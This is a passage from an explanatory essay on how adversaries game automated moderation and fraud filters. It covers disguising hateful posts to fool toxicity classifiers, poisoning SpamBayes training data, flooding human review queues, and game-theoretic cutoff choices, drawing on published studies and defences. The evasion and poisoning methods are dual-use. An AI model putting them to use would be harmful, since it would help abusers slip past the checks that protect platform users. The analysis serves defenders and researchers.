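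The comparison somewhat favors the character models, because both were trained on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, while all the word models were trained on tweets, which averaged about 20. A few typos or added words could matter less in a longer text, and the researchers found that the training data strongly affected how well a model resisted attacks. The result for removed spaces is more reliable, since it follows from how word models read text.

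Adversarial training recovered most of the loss from typos and added words, but it has limits. The defender has to guess which changes people will make, and there are far too many to cover. A comment of ten six-letter words has nearly ten million versions in which each word has one space inside it. Training on run-together posts did nothing for the word models, because the next run-together post was another word they had never seen. And the researchers tested each retrained model on the same kind of change it had trained on, much as Lowd and Meek did with padded spam, so the recovery shows little about the next trick. (A spell checker helped most models about as much against typos, without any retraining.)

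Removing the spaces and adding "love" lowered the F1 scores of all five word models to 0.01 or less, and those of the character models to 0.52 and 0.55. Gröndahl and colleagues compare adding words to the good-word attack on spam filters, and attribute both attacks' success to a mismatch between the models and the task. A post is hateful if any part of it is, however much friendly text surrounds that part, but these models score the average of the whole text.

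Pajola's thesis also suggests that more accurate classifiers can be more vulnerable to common words. Pajola trained combinations of 100 decision trees on the Wikipedia comments, gradually increasing the depth of the trees. Deeper trees classified ordinary comments better, but their performance dropped more when common words were present. The shallowest trees were the least accurate, but their performance did not drop.

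### What has happened to Perspective

Perspective became a standard tool anyway. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 research papers that use or study it. Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end on December 31, 2026, because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

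Jigsaw kept retraining the model without announcing every update. This helps against people who reuse old misspellings, but it makes cutoffs unreliable. When other researchers rescored a collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A site that kept the same cutoff would have unintentionally become much more lenient.

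The scores weren't calibrated to real comments either. Jigsaw normalised them on data in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity in such data, it means a chance of about 7.5% on a site where only 2% of comments are toxic.

A site can change its cutoff to allow for this, but a new cutoff can't restore information missing from the score. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that even the best cutoffs gave moderation services limited protection against disguised posts, and that aggressive retuning substantially reduced accuracy.

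### Why the most popular posts may be near the line

Many more people may have an incentive to post just inside the rules than to disguise violations, since disguise is only useful to people who want to break the rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, described this incentive in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018). He wrote that, according to the company's research, people engage more with content as it gets close to the line, "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

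Zuckerberg said the pattern held for almost every category, including revealing photos that weren't nude and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. He concluded that moving the line wouldn't solve the problem. If Facebook banned suggestive photos, the most revealing photos it still allowed would become the most popular.

The note gives no data, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect. Hartmann and colleagues cite some independent support for part of the claim. In one experiment, hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and an observational study found that toxic conversations on Twitter attracted more replies than others. (These findings also fit poorly with Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which assumes that such comments drive people away.) The studies show that people engage with toxic posts, but not that engagement peaks near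 a line or that the peak moves when the line does.

Zuckerberg's claim could be true without anyone aiming for the line. If engagement rises steadily as posts get more provocative, the most engaging posts a platform allows will always be just inside its line, wherever that is. Fraud can also pile up just below a merchant's cutoff without any gaming. Still, people who watch which posts succeed will learn to post near the line even if they never read the rules.

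### Reducing reach before the line

Zuckerberg's remedy was to show a post to fewer people the closer it gets to the line. A small example shows how this changes the incentive. Measure how provocative a post is on a scale from 0 up, and suppose that the platform removes posts at 10 and above. A harmless post gets 50 reactions for every 1,000 people who see it, and each step up the scale adds ten more. An author who wants reactions cares about this product:

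reactions = people reached × share who react

With a removal cutoff alone, every permitted post reaches 1,000 people. If a weak penalty begins at a score of 5, reach falls steadily from 1,000 people at that score to 800 at the cutoff. With a strong penalty that begins at the same score, reach falls steadily to zero at the cutoff.

| How provocative the post is | Reactions with a cutoff only | With a weak penalty | With a strong penalty |
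|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 110 | 106 | 88 |
| 8 | 130 | 114 | 52 |
| 9 | 140 | 118 | 28 |
| 9.9 | 149 | 120 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only a cutoff, the author gets the most reactions from the most provocative post that stays up. Under the strong penalty, a post at 5 gets the most reactions, and each step beyond that gets fewer. The weak penalty changes very little, because reach falls more slowly than the post's appeal rises. The platform has to cut the reach of a post at 9.9 by about a third to make it no better for the author than a post at 5. A platform that cuts the reach of borderline posts by a few percent would annoy their authors without giving them a reason to stop.

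The strong penalty also removes the sudden drop at the line. With a cutoff alone, an author who edits a post from 10 to 9.9 gains 149 reactions. With the strong penalty, the same edit gains three, so authors have little reason to probe for the exact cutoff. They might instead gather around 5, where the penalty starts, but their posts would be milder and a small error in either direction would matter much less.

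All of this assumes that authors care about reach and notice when it changes. Zuckerberg expected the penalty to discourage provocative posts and reported "significant progress", but his note includes no data on how authors responded.

### Penalties on permitted speech

The people who lose reach under this system haven't broken any rule. A removal is at least visible, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says people can appeal most decisions. An author whose post reaches 400 people instead of 1,000 may think it was dull. Authors who can't tell a penalty from a lack of interest will find it hard to contest and can't learn from it, which weakens the incentive it was meant to create. Telling authors about the penalty would fix both problems, but would also give adversaries feedback they could use to probe the system.

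Zuckerberg partly accepted the objection. He proposed showing people fewer borderline posts by default but letting them turn this off, because the posts don't violate the standards.

The penalty also depends on a score, and scores are least reliable in this range. Gröndahl and colleagues ran five of their hate speech models on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which is close to what Facebook meant by borderline. Four of the models labelled between 60% and 77% of these tweets as hate speech. The fifth did better only because many of the words were missing from its vocabulary. Perspective's score for "I love you" rose from 0.02 to 0.77 when the researchers put a swear word in the middle.

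These errors also affect some kinds of text more than others. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective tended to score too high on replies that argue against hate and on slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, among other texts. They also cite Jigsaw's own early tests, in which the sentence "I am a gay man" scored too high. In January 2025 the digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging made many mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

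Many of these errors have no effect under a single cutoff, because a permitted post that scores too high keeps its full reach as long as it stays below the cutoff. The graded system replaces a few large errors with many smaller ones. In the example above, a post that is really a 5 but scores 8 would reach 1,000 people under the single cutoff and 400 under the strong penalty.

Gradual demotion also gives more people a reason to disguise their posts, because the score determines a post's reach but readers react to its actual content. With only a cutoff, a permitted post that scores 9 gains nothing from a lower score. Under the strong penalty, disguising it to score 5 would raise its reactions from 28 to 140. Gradual demotion therefore removes the reward for posting just under the line only if authors can't change the score without changing what readers react to. The tests of 2017 and 2018 showed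 that they often could.

### Meta's changes in 2023 and 2025

Meta has since moved away from applying this penalty to everyone. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) lists the changes. In December 2021 the company added penalties for hostile speech to its guideline on borderline content. In June 2023 it stopped demoting borderline posts about vaccines, and in October 2023 it removed the whole guideline, explaining that it now took a "personalized ranking approach". In July 2025 it removed fourteen more guidelines, including those on sensationalist health posts and on content from repeat violators.

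Borderline posts still lose some reach. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) says that Facebook makes suggestive photos, profanity, gory images and borderline hate speech less visible to people who prefer not to see them. Meta treats posts that probably break the rules as a separate category, and may vary their penalty based on the confidence of its systems' predictions and the poster's past violations.

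Personalisation partly answers the objection about permitted speech, since people who want provocative posts can see them. It also weakens the incentive to post milder content. If the strong penalty in the example applies to only some of the 1,000 people, a post at 9.9 still beats one at 5 unless the penalty covers at least a third of them. The share needed is probably higher, because people who dislike such posts would have reacted to them less anyway. An author whose followers enjoy posts near the line may hardly notice the penalty.

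In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation*). He acknowledged that this meant Meta would catch less bad content. The filters would focus on illegal and severe violations. Meta would act on milder ones only after a user reported them, which makes mass reporting a more attractive tactic.

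### What the published figures show

Meta has since published results in several forms, including precision and prevalence. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how much of what people see breaks a given rule, based on samples that reviewers label.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
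| Late 2024 | one or two in ten removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the start | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | global precision above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram | increased |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | global precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

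The 75% figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced the global measure of precision, and The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes the results. The latest numbers are from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

A platform that removes less content will make fewer mistakes even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a platform goes from 1,000 removals, 150 of them wrong, to 410 removals, 37 of them wrong. Its mistakes fall by 75%, but its error rate falls only from 15% to 9%, and its correct removals drop from 850 to 373. These numbers are invented, but Meta did report acting on less content in many policy areas after the change. Social Media Today made the same criticism, calling Meta's summary misleading because less enforcement means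 more harm.

On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content roughly tripled between late 2024 and the middle of 2026. Higher cutoffs may be part of the reason, but Meta has given several others. It attributed the increase in early 2025 partly to more people sharing such content, and the increase in 2026 to world events. In between, it changed how it trained reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. Earlier in 2026, Meta said its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so some of the latest increase could come from the change in measurement.

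In contrast, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Most categories stayed about the same, so there is no sign that rule-breaking posts surged in every category once the cutoffs rose.

### Why the amount of gaming stays unknown

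None of these figures measures threshold gaming. Precision covers only posts that Meta removed, so it leaves out posts that were successfully disguised. Meta's proactive rate leaves them out too, because it covers only violating posts that Meta acted on. It is the share of those posts that Meta found before anyone reported them.

Prevalence should include disguised posts, because reviewers label a sample of posts whether or not the filter flagged them. But it doesn't distinguish posts whose authors fooled the filter from posts the filter would have missed anyway. Raising a cutoff makes the two harder to tell apart, because posts that scored just above the old cutoff now stay up even if no author changes anything. Prevalence also counts only posts that break a rule, so it excludes borderline ones. A platform could fill up with posts written to stay just within the rules while its prevalence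 figures stayed flat.

Meta's estimate of its mistakes in late 2024 also left out its action against large-scale adversarial spam, where people most obviously try to beat the filters.

Counts of new posts by score would be more informative. A platform that raises its removal cutoff could check whether authors submit more and more posts in the newly permitted range over the following weeks, just as a merchant can move a cutoff and watch the orders next to it. Meta has the data, but its enforcement reports don't break posts down by score.

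## Attacks on the band of cases sent to human review

Most of the tricks described so far, such as padding an email or disguising a post, stop working if the item lands in the review band, because a person looks at it instead of only a program. Adversaries can keep a harmful item out of the band by pushing its score below the lower cutoff, or they can fill the band with so many cases that reviewers don't get to the harmful one.

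A message needs more disguise to avoid human review than to avoid being blocked. In Wittel and Wu's test of SpamBayes, an advert needed about twice as many added words to pass as legitimate as to be labelled unsure. Adversaries can also flood the review queue, which takes less skill because the planted items only have to look doubtful. These items can be harmless, so the sender risks little if someone reads them.

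### How SpamBayes became unsure of almost all spam

The SpamBayes poisoning study provides one of the clearest measurements of a review band filling up, in this case because of a defence. SpamBayes scores each message from 0 to 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and unsure in between.

Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker sends it emails stuffed with ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are a sign of spam. Before some smoothing, SpamBayes scores a word like this:

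word score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the training mail consists of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "spreadsheet" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If 101 attack emails containing the word are added to the training spam, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. The score of a more common word, found in 50 spam and 400 legitimate messages, would rise only from 0.11 to 0.27. The attack most raises the scores of the less common words in legitimate mail.

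In the experiment, attack emails made up 1% of the training messages and contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet. The retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Emails built from a standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The attack emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail combined. An administrator who checked message sizes would probably notice them.

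A more focused version tries to block one particular email. In tests on 20 target emails, the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target and sent 300 emails to a mailbox of 5,000 messages. This changed the label of 60% of the targets.

The attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues hoped that new cutoffs could separate the two again. They trained the filter on half of the training mail, scored the other half, and counted the mistakes that each possible cutoff would make. They set the lower cutoff where 5% of those mistakes would be missed spam, and the upper one where 95% would be. (They also tried 10% and 90%.)

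With the new cutoffs, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training mail.

This defence was a complete success at preventing false positives, but half of the mail in the test was spam, so about half of all mail now went into the review band, where somebody would have to read it. The attack now created extra review work instead of sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. As Nelson and colleagues point out, a filter that sends everything for review saves its user no time. A three-way filter's error rate therefore means little without the share of items it sends for review.

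The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact, worked better. It tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains it again with the new message added, and compares how well the two versions label 50 other messages. The defender repeats this with five random samples and discards the message if it lowers accuracy too much. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly labelled legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while the worst of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A cutoff between those figures rejected every dictionary email and none of the ordinary spam.

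This defence could not detect the focused attack, because that attack harms a future email and the harm may not show up in existing mail. The defence also has its own cutoff, and an attacker might stay under it by spreading the dictionary over many smaller emails, though the researchers didn't test this.

### How many cases it takes to swamp a team

An attacker who can't alter the training data can send more cases than the reviewers can handle. Suppose 2,000 ordinary cases a day fall in the review band and the team can review 2,500. If an adversary adds 8,000 more, the team can review only a quarter of the total. The table assumes that reviewers pick cases at random.

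| Planted cases | All cases | Share reviewed | Ordinary cases left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 100% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% | 1,500 |
| 23,000 | 25,000 | 10% | 1,800 |

The first 500 planted cases only use up the reviewers' spare capacity. After that, each added case lowers the chance of a review by less than the one before. Planting 3,000 cases halves the chance, but cutting it to a tenth takes 23,000.

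If the team reads every case, the flood causes a delay instead. The team can clear 500 more cases a day than normally arrive, so one day with 8,000 planted cases leaves a backlog of 7,500, which takes 15 days to clear.

Reviewers may also get less accurate under pressure. By the end of 2021, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about customers' transactions, many of them months old, according to the *Consent Order* (2023) from New York's financial regulator, NYDFS. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel reports that a few outside contractors had cleared more than 73,000 alerts, and that over half of these clearances failed a later quality check. The auditors checked contractors whose work was already in doubt, so this is weak evidence about reviewers in general. But a team that clears its backlog with this many failed reviews hasn't really recovered from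 the overload.

Automated reviewers could raise the limit. Meta said in December 2025 that large language models had beaten both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting celebrity impersonations in one test, and that it planned to need less human review in areas that are easy to automate. (Floods aimed at language model gates raise problems of their own, which come later.)

### Passing or blocking what nobody has read

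A platform with an overloaded queue needs a default action for the cases it can't review. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 ordinary cases are harmful. On a normal day the team catches all of them. During the flood of 8,000, it reviews 500 ordinary cases and catches about 150 harmful ones. The unread cases include 450 harmful items, 1,050 legitimate ones and 6,000 planted ones. At the earlier costs of 100 for a miss and 20 for a wrongful block, the two defaults compare like this:

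| Default | Effect on ordinary cases | Cost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 450 harmful items pass | 45,000 | Fraudsters and rule-breakers with items in the queue |
| Block | 1,050 legitimate items fail | 21,000 | Anyone who wants to silence or obstruct other users |

Blocking costs less here, but the flood can keep the defender from seeing this. The planted items lower the harmful share of the queue from 30% to 6%. Of the 7,050 harmless items now in the queue, 6,000 belong to the attacker, who doesn't care what happens to them. If the defender takes them for genuine items, blocking seems to hurt 7,050 innocent senders at a cost of 141,000, and letting everything through looks like the obvious choice.

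An item waiting for human review is still effectively blocked or passed until someone gets to it. For example, a held payment can't go through, while a post may stay visible to users.

Platforms had to choose between the two defaults in 2020, when the pandemic, rather than an attack, left them without many of their reviewers. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers could handle or let its software remove more videos without review. It chose the second option. Removals more than doubled from the previous quarter, and more than tripled for suspected violent extremism and content that might harm children. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

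The 50% suggests that the software made many more mistakes, but it is not an overall error rate, because people appealed fewer than 3% of the removals. YouTube limited the harm by giving strikes, its formal penalties, only if a person had reviewed the video or YouTube had very high confidence in the decision. Any platform that blocks by default could do the same, so that a wrongful block does less harm to the user.

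Facebook's results were more mixed. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) says that action against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million items in one quarter as automation improved, while action on suicide and self-injury fell because it relied more on human reviewers. *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (Gizmodo, 2020) reports that the latter fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. But the number had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, and Facebook didn't send reviewers home until March 2020, so the loss of reviewers probably explains only part of the decline.

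Facebook also couldn't always offer appeals, and it couldn't calculate the prevalence of nudity or violent content that quarter because it prioritized removing content over measuring it. The shortage of reviewers made errors more likely and harder to count.

For some user reports, Meta used the opposite default and left posts up. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the company had automatically closed certain reports to reduce its reviewers' workload, while keeping potentially "high-risk" ones open. One Instagram post denying the Holocaust stayed up after six reports. Automated systems handled four of them, and human reviewers wrongly cleared the post after the other two, so more reviewers might not have helped. In May 2023, more than three years into the pandemic, Meta automatically closed an appeal about the same post under the same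 policies. Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* (2024) says that the settings had changed by then and only the old label remained, and that the company no longer uses automation to make up for pandemic shortages.

After the attacks on Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta faced a surge of violent posts. The Oversight Board reports that Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its systems needed to remove posts from Israel and Gaza. Its systems removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital based on a score, then automatically rejected the user's appeal, without anyone at the company looking at the video. The Board thinks the lower cutoff may have contributed to this outcome.

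### Have adversaries flooded reviewers on purpose?

The best-documented deliberate attacks on review are campaigns of false reports. Meta calls this mass reporting, which it defines as people working together to report an account or post so that the platform wrongly removes it. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, describes a network in Vietnam that reported activists and other critics of the government. The network sent hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against its targets, mostly from real and duplicate accounts. Meta also removed a network in Russia that had repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations (Meta, 2022).

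These networks wanted wrong decisions about particular people. Exhausting the reviewers would have been a side effect, and Meta doesn't say in its summaries whether it happened or how many of the false reports succeeded. But a long review queue can also help silence a target. If a platform hides reported posts until someone reviews them, the posts stay hidden while they wait, even if the reviewer eventually rejects every complaint.

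The evidence for floods against payment checks is much weaker. Gerhard Oosthuizen of Entersekt, which sells authentication software, says in IT-Online that criminals with working cards flood 3-D Secure with traffic. When it responds too slowly, he says, it "gets bypassed" and the fraudulent payments go through unchecked. This is plausible, and would mean that criminals deliberately exploit the default of letting payments through. But Oosthuizen names no bank and gives no figures for such payments. The article's figure of a 137% rise in flooding attacks covers such attacks in general, not just those on 3-D Secure.

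Well-documented backlogs of financial alerts have more ordinary causes than attacks, such as rapid growth. Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020. BankersOnline reports that the backlog at Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, grew from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, partly because the company failed to predict how customer growth would affect alerts. Criminals could still benefit from such a backlog.

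U.S. Bank avoided a backlog by limiting the number of alerts to suit its staff. According to an agreed statement of facts from the U.S. Department of Justice, one monitoring system produced a fixed number of alerts each month, which the bank cut from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. In June 2013, another part of the monitoring flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, and the bank investigated fewer than 100 of them. A fixed quota can also hide an attack, because planted transactions that score higher than genuine ones push them off the list without changing the number of alerts.

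Even a crowded review band may contain few attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) obtained data from a security company that runs a phishing website detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, or about 290 a day, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data.

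The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. They found no sign of the mathematically optimised attacks that dominate academic research. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reused 100 of these pages and notes that two researchers inferred each phisher's strategy from the page, an inference that nobody can confirm without asking the phisher. The sample also covers only one detector's uncertain cases in one month. Still, a defender whose review queue suddenly doubles should consider that the training data may be out of date before assuming an attack.

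### Choosing which cases to read

A team that can't read everything could pick cases at random, which stops an adversary from timing a flood so that a harmful item ends up at the back of the queue. In the example, each item has a 25% chance of being reviewed, whatever its sender does. That is poor protection against a fraudster who needs to succeed only once, but someone who sends 20 harmful items has only a 0.3% chance that reviewers miss all of them. Random review is most useful when one discovery is enough to close the account.

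Its drawback is that 2,000 of the 2,500 reviews are wasted on planted items. Ranking cases by possible harm can do better. If a bank reviews the largest payments first, 8,000 planted payments of £5 go to the bottom of the queue. To crowd out real fraud, the adversary would have to plant large payments, which ties up a lot of money.

Ranking the review queue by seriousness works less well when seriousness is easy to fake. Anyone can claim that a harmless post shows child abuse, so ranking by the category of the complaint encourages people to exaggerate. Low-priority cases can also go unread indefinitely, which gives rule-breakers a new cutoff to stay under. Rosen reported for Facebook in 2020 that the company had prioritised the most harmful content, but gave no figures showing how well the ranking worked.

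### Limits on each sender

A daily limit on how many cases one account can add to the queue forces an attacker to use more accounts. At ten cases per account, planting 8,000 in a day takes 800 accounts. But accounts can be cheap. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that an operation in Pakistan had mass-produced. Meta believes the operation was probably storing them so that they would look established when used. There is no evidence that anyone meant to flood reviewers with them, but that many accounts could plant 8,000 cases a day for 71 days even if each one submitted only a single case.

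Limits work better on something the adversary can't easily multiply, such as a bank account with a long history. To counter mass reporting, a platform can also combine all complaints about the same post into one case, so that a thousand reports take up one review. This works as long as the platform doesn't treat the number of reports as proof.

A limit on how many cases go to human review is safer if it holds or refuses the extra cases instead of letting them through unexamined. U.S. Bank had a policy that an account couldn't trigger a new alert within 90 days of its last one, however suspicious its activity became. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, reports that a review of just three of the bank's monitoring rules found about 6,888 useful alerts that this policy had suppressed. A customer who knew about the policy could have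 triggered a harmless alert and then moved money for 90 days without triggering another.

Checks that take little compute can also filter out a large volume of cases before they reach the review queue. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers, the first of which are designed to stop attacks that depend on volume. Few events reach the last layer, where the slower and more elaborate models are most useful.

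### Auditing confident decisions

None of these measures catches a harmful item that scored too low for the review queue. To find such items, someone has to check a random sample of those that scored below the queue's cutoff.

The sample can be small if the defender samples each score range separately. In the earlier example, a spammer's 500 messages raised the share of spam at a score of 0.02 to about 35%. Twenty random checks at that score would find about seven spam messages, when the defender would expect fewer than one. If the 1,500 messages at that score were mixed in with a million others that passed, 1,000 random checks across all of them would probably include none of the spammer's 500.

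U.S. Bank ran audits like this for years. Its investigators sampled activity just below the alert limits to see how much of it was suspicious enough to report to the authorities. In late 2009 they had filed reports on 17 of 47 cases, or 36% (the bank's own memo says 26%). By November 2011 the average over the past year was 50%, according to FinCEN, and the U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80% for the four monitoring rules the bank tested. With so much reportable activity just below them, the alert limits were clearly in the wrong place.

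Staff wanted to lower the limits but didn't have enough investigators, so in April 2012 the bank stopped the audits instead. The reason given in the official minutes was that most of the customers in question would cross the limit eventually, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind this claim. When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million.

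Audits just below a cutoff can also miss well-disguised items, which may score far lower. A defender needs to check some items in every score range, including those the filter blocks, to find false positives there.

The same reviewers handle these checks and the queue, and both U.S. Bank and Facebook gave up measurement when reviewers were short. A defender who wants to keep auditing during a flood of cases has to reserve reviews for audits beforehand. For the team in the example, reserving 100 reviews a day would take 4% of its capacity and allow 20 checks in each of five score ranges.

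## Choosing cutoffs against an opponent who adapts

The cost rule for setting cutoffs works only if senders don't respond to the cutoff. When they do, the best cutoff depends on how they will react, and their best reaction depends on the cutoff. Game theory studies such decisions, usually by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

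### The cheapest disguise and the filter's reply

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. The spammer knows the filter's weights and cutoff and looks for the set of changes that gets a message through with the least effort. The earlier mortgage advert scored 7 against a cutoff of 3. If every added word takes the same effort, the easiest disguise is to add "meeting" and "attached", which lower the score by 2 points each. The spammer makes the changes only if delivery is worth more than the effort, so a very suspicious message may not be worth disguising.

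In response, for each message that would normally pass, the filter identifies which spam messages the spammer would disguise as that one and adds their probability to the probability that the message is spam.

Suppose that a correct decision is worth 1 to the filter's owner, a missed spam −1 and a wrongful block −10, as in one of the paper's tests. Blocking a wording then pays only if more than 5.5 spam messages use it for every legitimate one. Wording B is the cheapest disguise for wording A:

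| Wording | Mail before spammers adapt | Filter's decision | Mail after they adapt | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 spam, 1 legitimate | block | 0 spam, 1 legitimate | pass |
| B | 1 spam, 5 legitimate | pass | 61 spam, 5 legitimate | block |

The filter now blocks the disguise and passes the original wording, because a spammer who expects the old filter would no longer send it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add or replace up to 20 words or, in one version, add up to 200 characters. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the penalty for a wrongful block was 10.

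| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter recovered completely against added words. It also made no false positives in that case, while the ordinary filter made two. The new filter avoided them for the same reason that it passes wording A in the example.

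These results depend on strong assumptions. The spammer and the filter's designer know each other's costs and the original filter's weights, and the designer knows exactly how the spammer will choose a disguise. Each side moves only once, and the spammer assumes that the filter won't change. In the example, a spammer who learned about the new filter could go back to wording A and get through.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the game for many rounds. The filter designed to account for disguised spam outperformed the ordinary one in every round, but when the spammer could only add words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Words the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. The words then stopped being signs of spam, the spammer went back to them, and the filter's performance kept switching between two levels.

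### Drawing the cutoff at random

A fixed cutoff has the same problem. Attackers who know it will stay just below it, and if they all do that, the defender can gain by lowering it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found that in most cases the defender should randomise the cutoff, and worked out the probability of using each one.

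In their model, an attacker who chooses the attack *v* receives:

payoff = *R*(*v*) − (detection cost, if the defender detects the attack)

*R*(*v*) is the reward from the attack. The attacker keeps it even if detected, just as the maker of a malicious app keeps the money it earned before the app store removed it. The detection cost is the future income the attacker loses. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms.

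Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only cutoffs on the attacker's reward, which flag everything that would earn an attacker at least a certain amount. With 20 possible attacks, the defender then has only 21 cutoffs to compare, rather than over a million ways to choose which attacks to flag. Most filters, by contrast, apply their cutoffs to the estimated likelihood of harm.

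For example, suppose three attacks have rewards of 20, 40 and 60, and detection costs the attacker 100.

| Reward | Chance of detection | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 60 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 |

The attacker has no reason to prefer any of the three. The defender can produce these chances by setting the cutoff at 40 for a random 20% of cases and at 60 for another 20%, and flagging nothing in the rest. Each cutoff's probability is the increase in reward at that cutoff divided by the attacker's loss from being detected, here 20/100.

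This indifference is only one condition for an equilibrium. The defender must also have no reason to prefer one of the cutoffs, and that depends on how many honest users each cutoff would flag. Suppose there are 900 honest users and 100 attackers, a false alarm costs 20, and detecting an attacker is worth 100 to the defender. The two sides are in equilibrium if they behave like this:

| Reward for such behaviour | Honest users | Attackers | Value of flagging the attackers | Cost of the false alarms |
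|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 540 | 28 | 2,800 | 10,800 |
| 40 | 270 | 54 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| 60 | 90 | 18 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The defender never flags the first row, and flagging either of the other two gains as much as it loses on average. In those two rows, attackers choose 40 three times as often as 60, just as honest users do. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that attackers copy honest behaviour in this way wherever the defender is unsure whether to flag.

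The benefit of randomising shows up when attackers know the defender's rule and choose their best response to it:

| Defender's rule | Attackers choose | Attackers' total payoff | Cost of false alarms | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 60 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Cutoff at 60 | 40 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 5,800 |
| Cutoff at 40 | 20 | 2,000 | 7,200 | 9,200 |
| Randomised cutoff | any | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3,800 |

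The randomised cutoff limits attackers to the same payoff as the strict cutoff at 40, with a quarter as many false alarms. The defender loses about a third less than with the best fixed cutoff.

### Attackers who get nothing when caught

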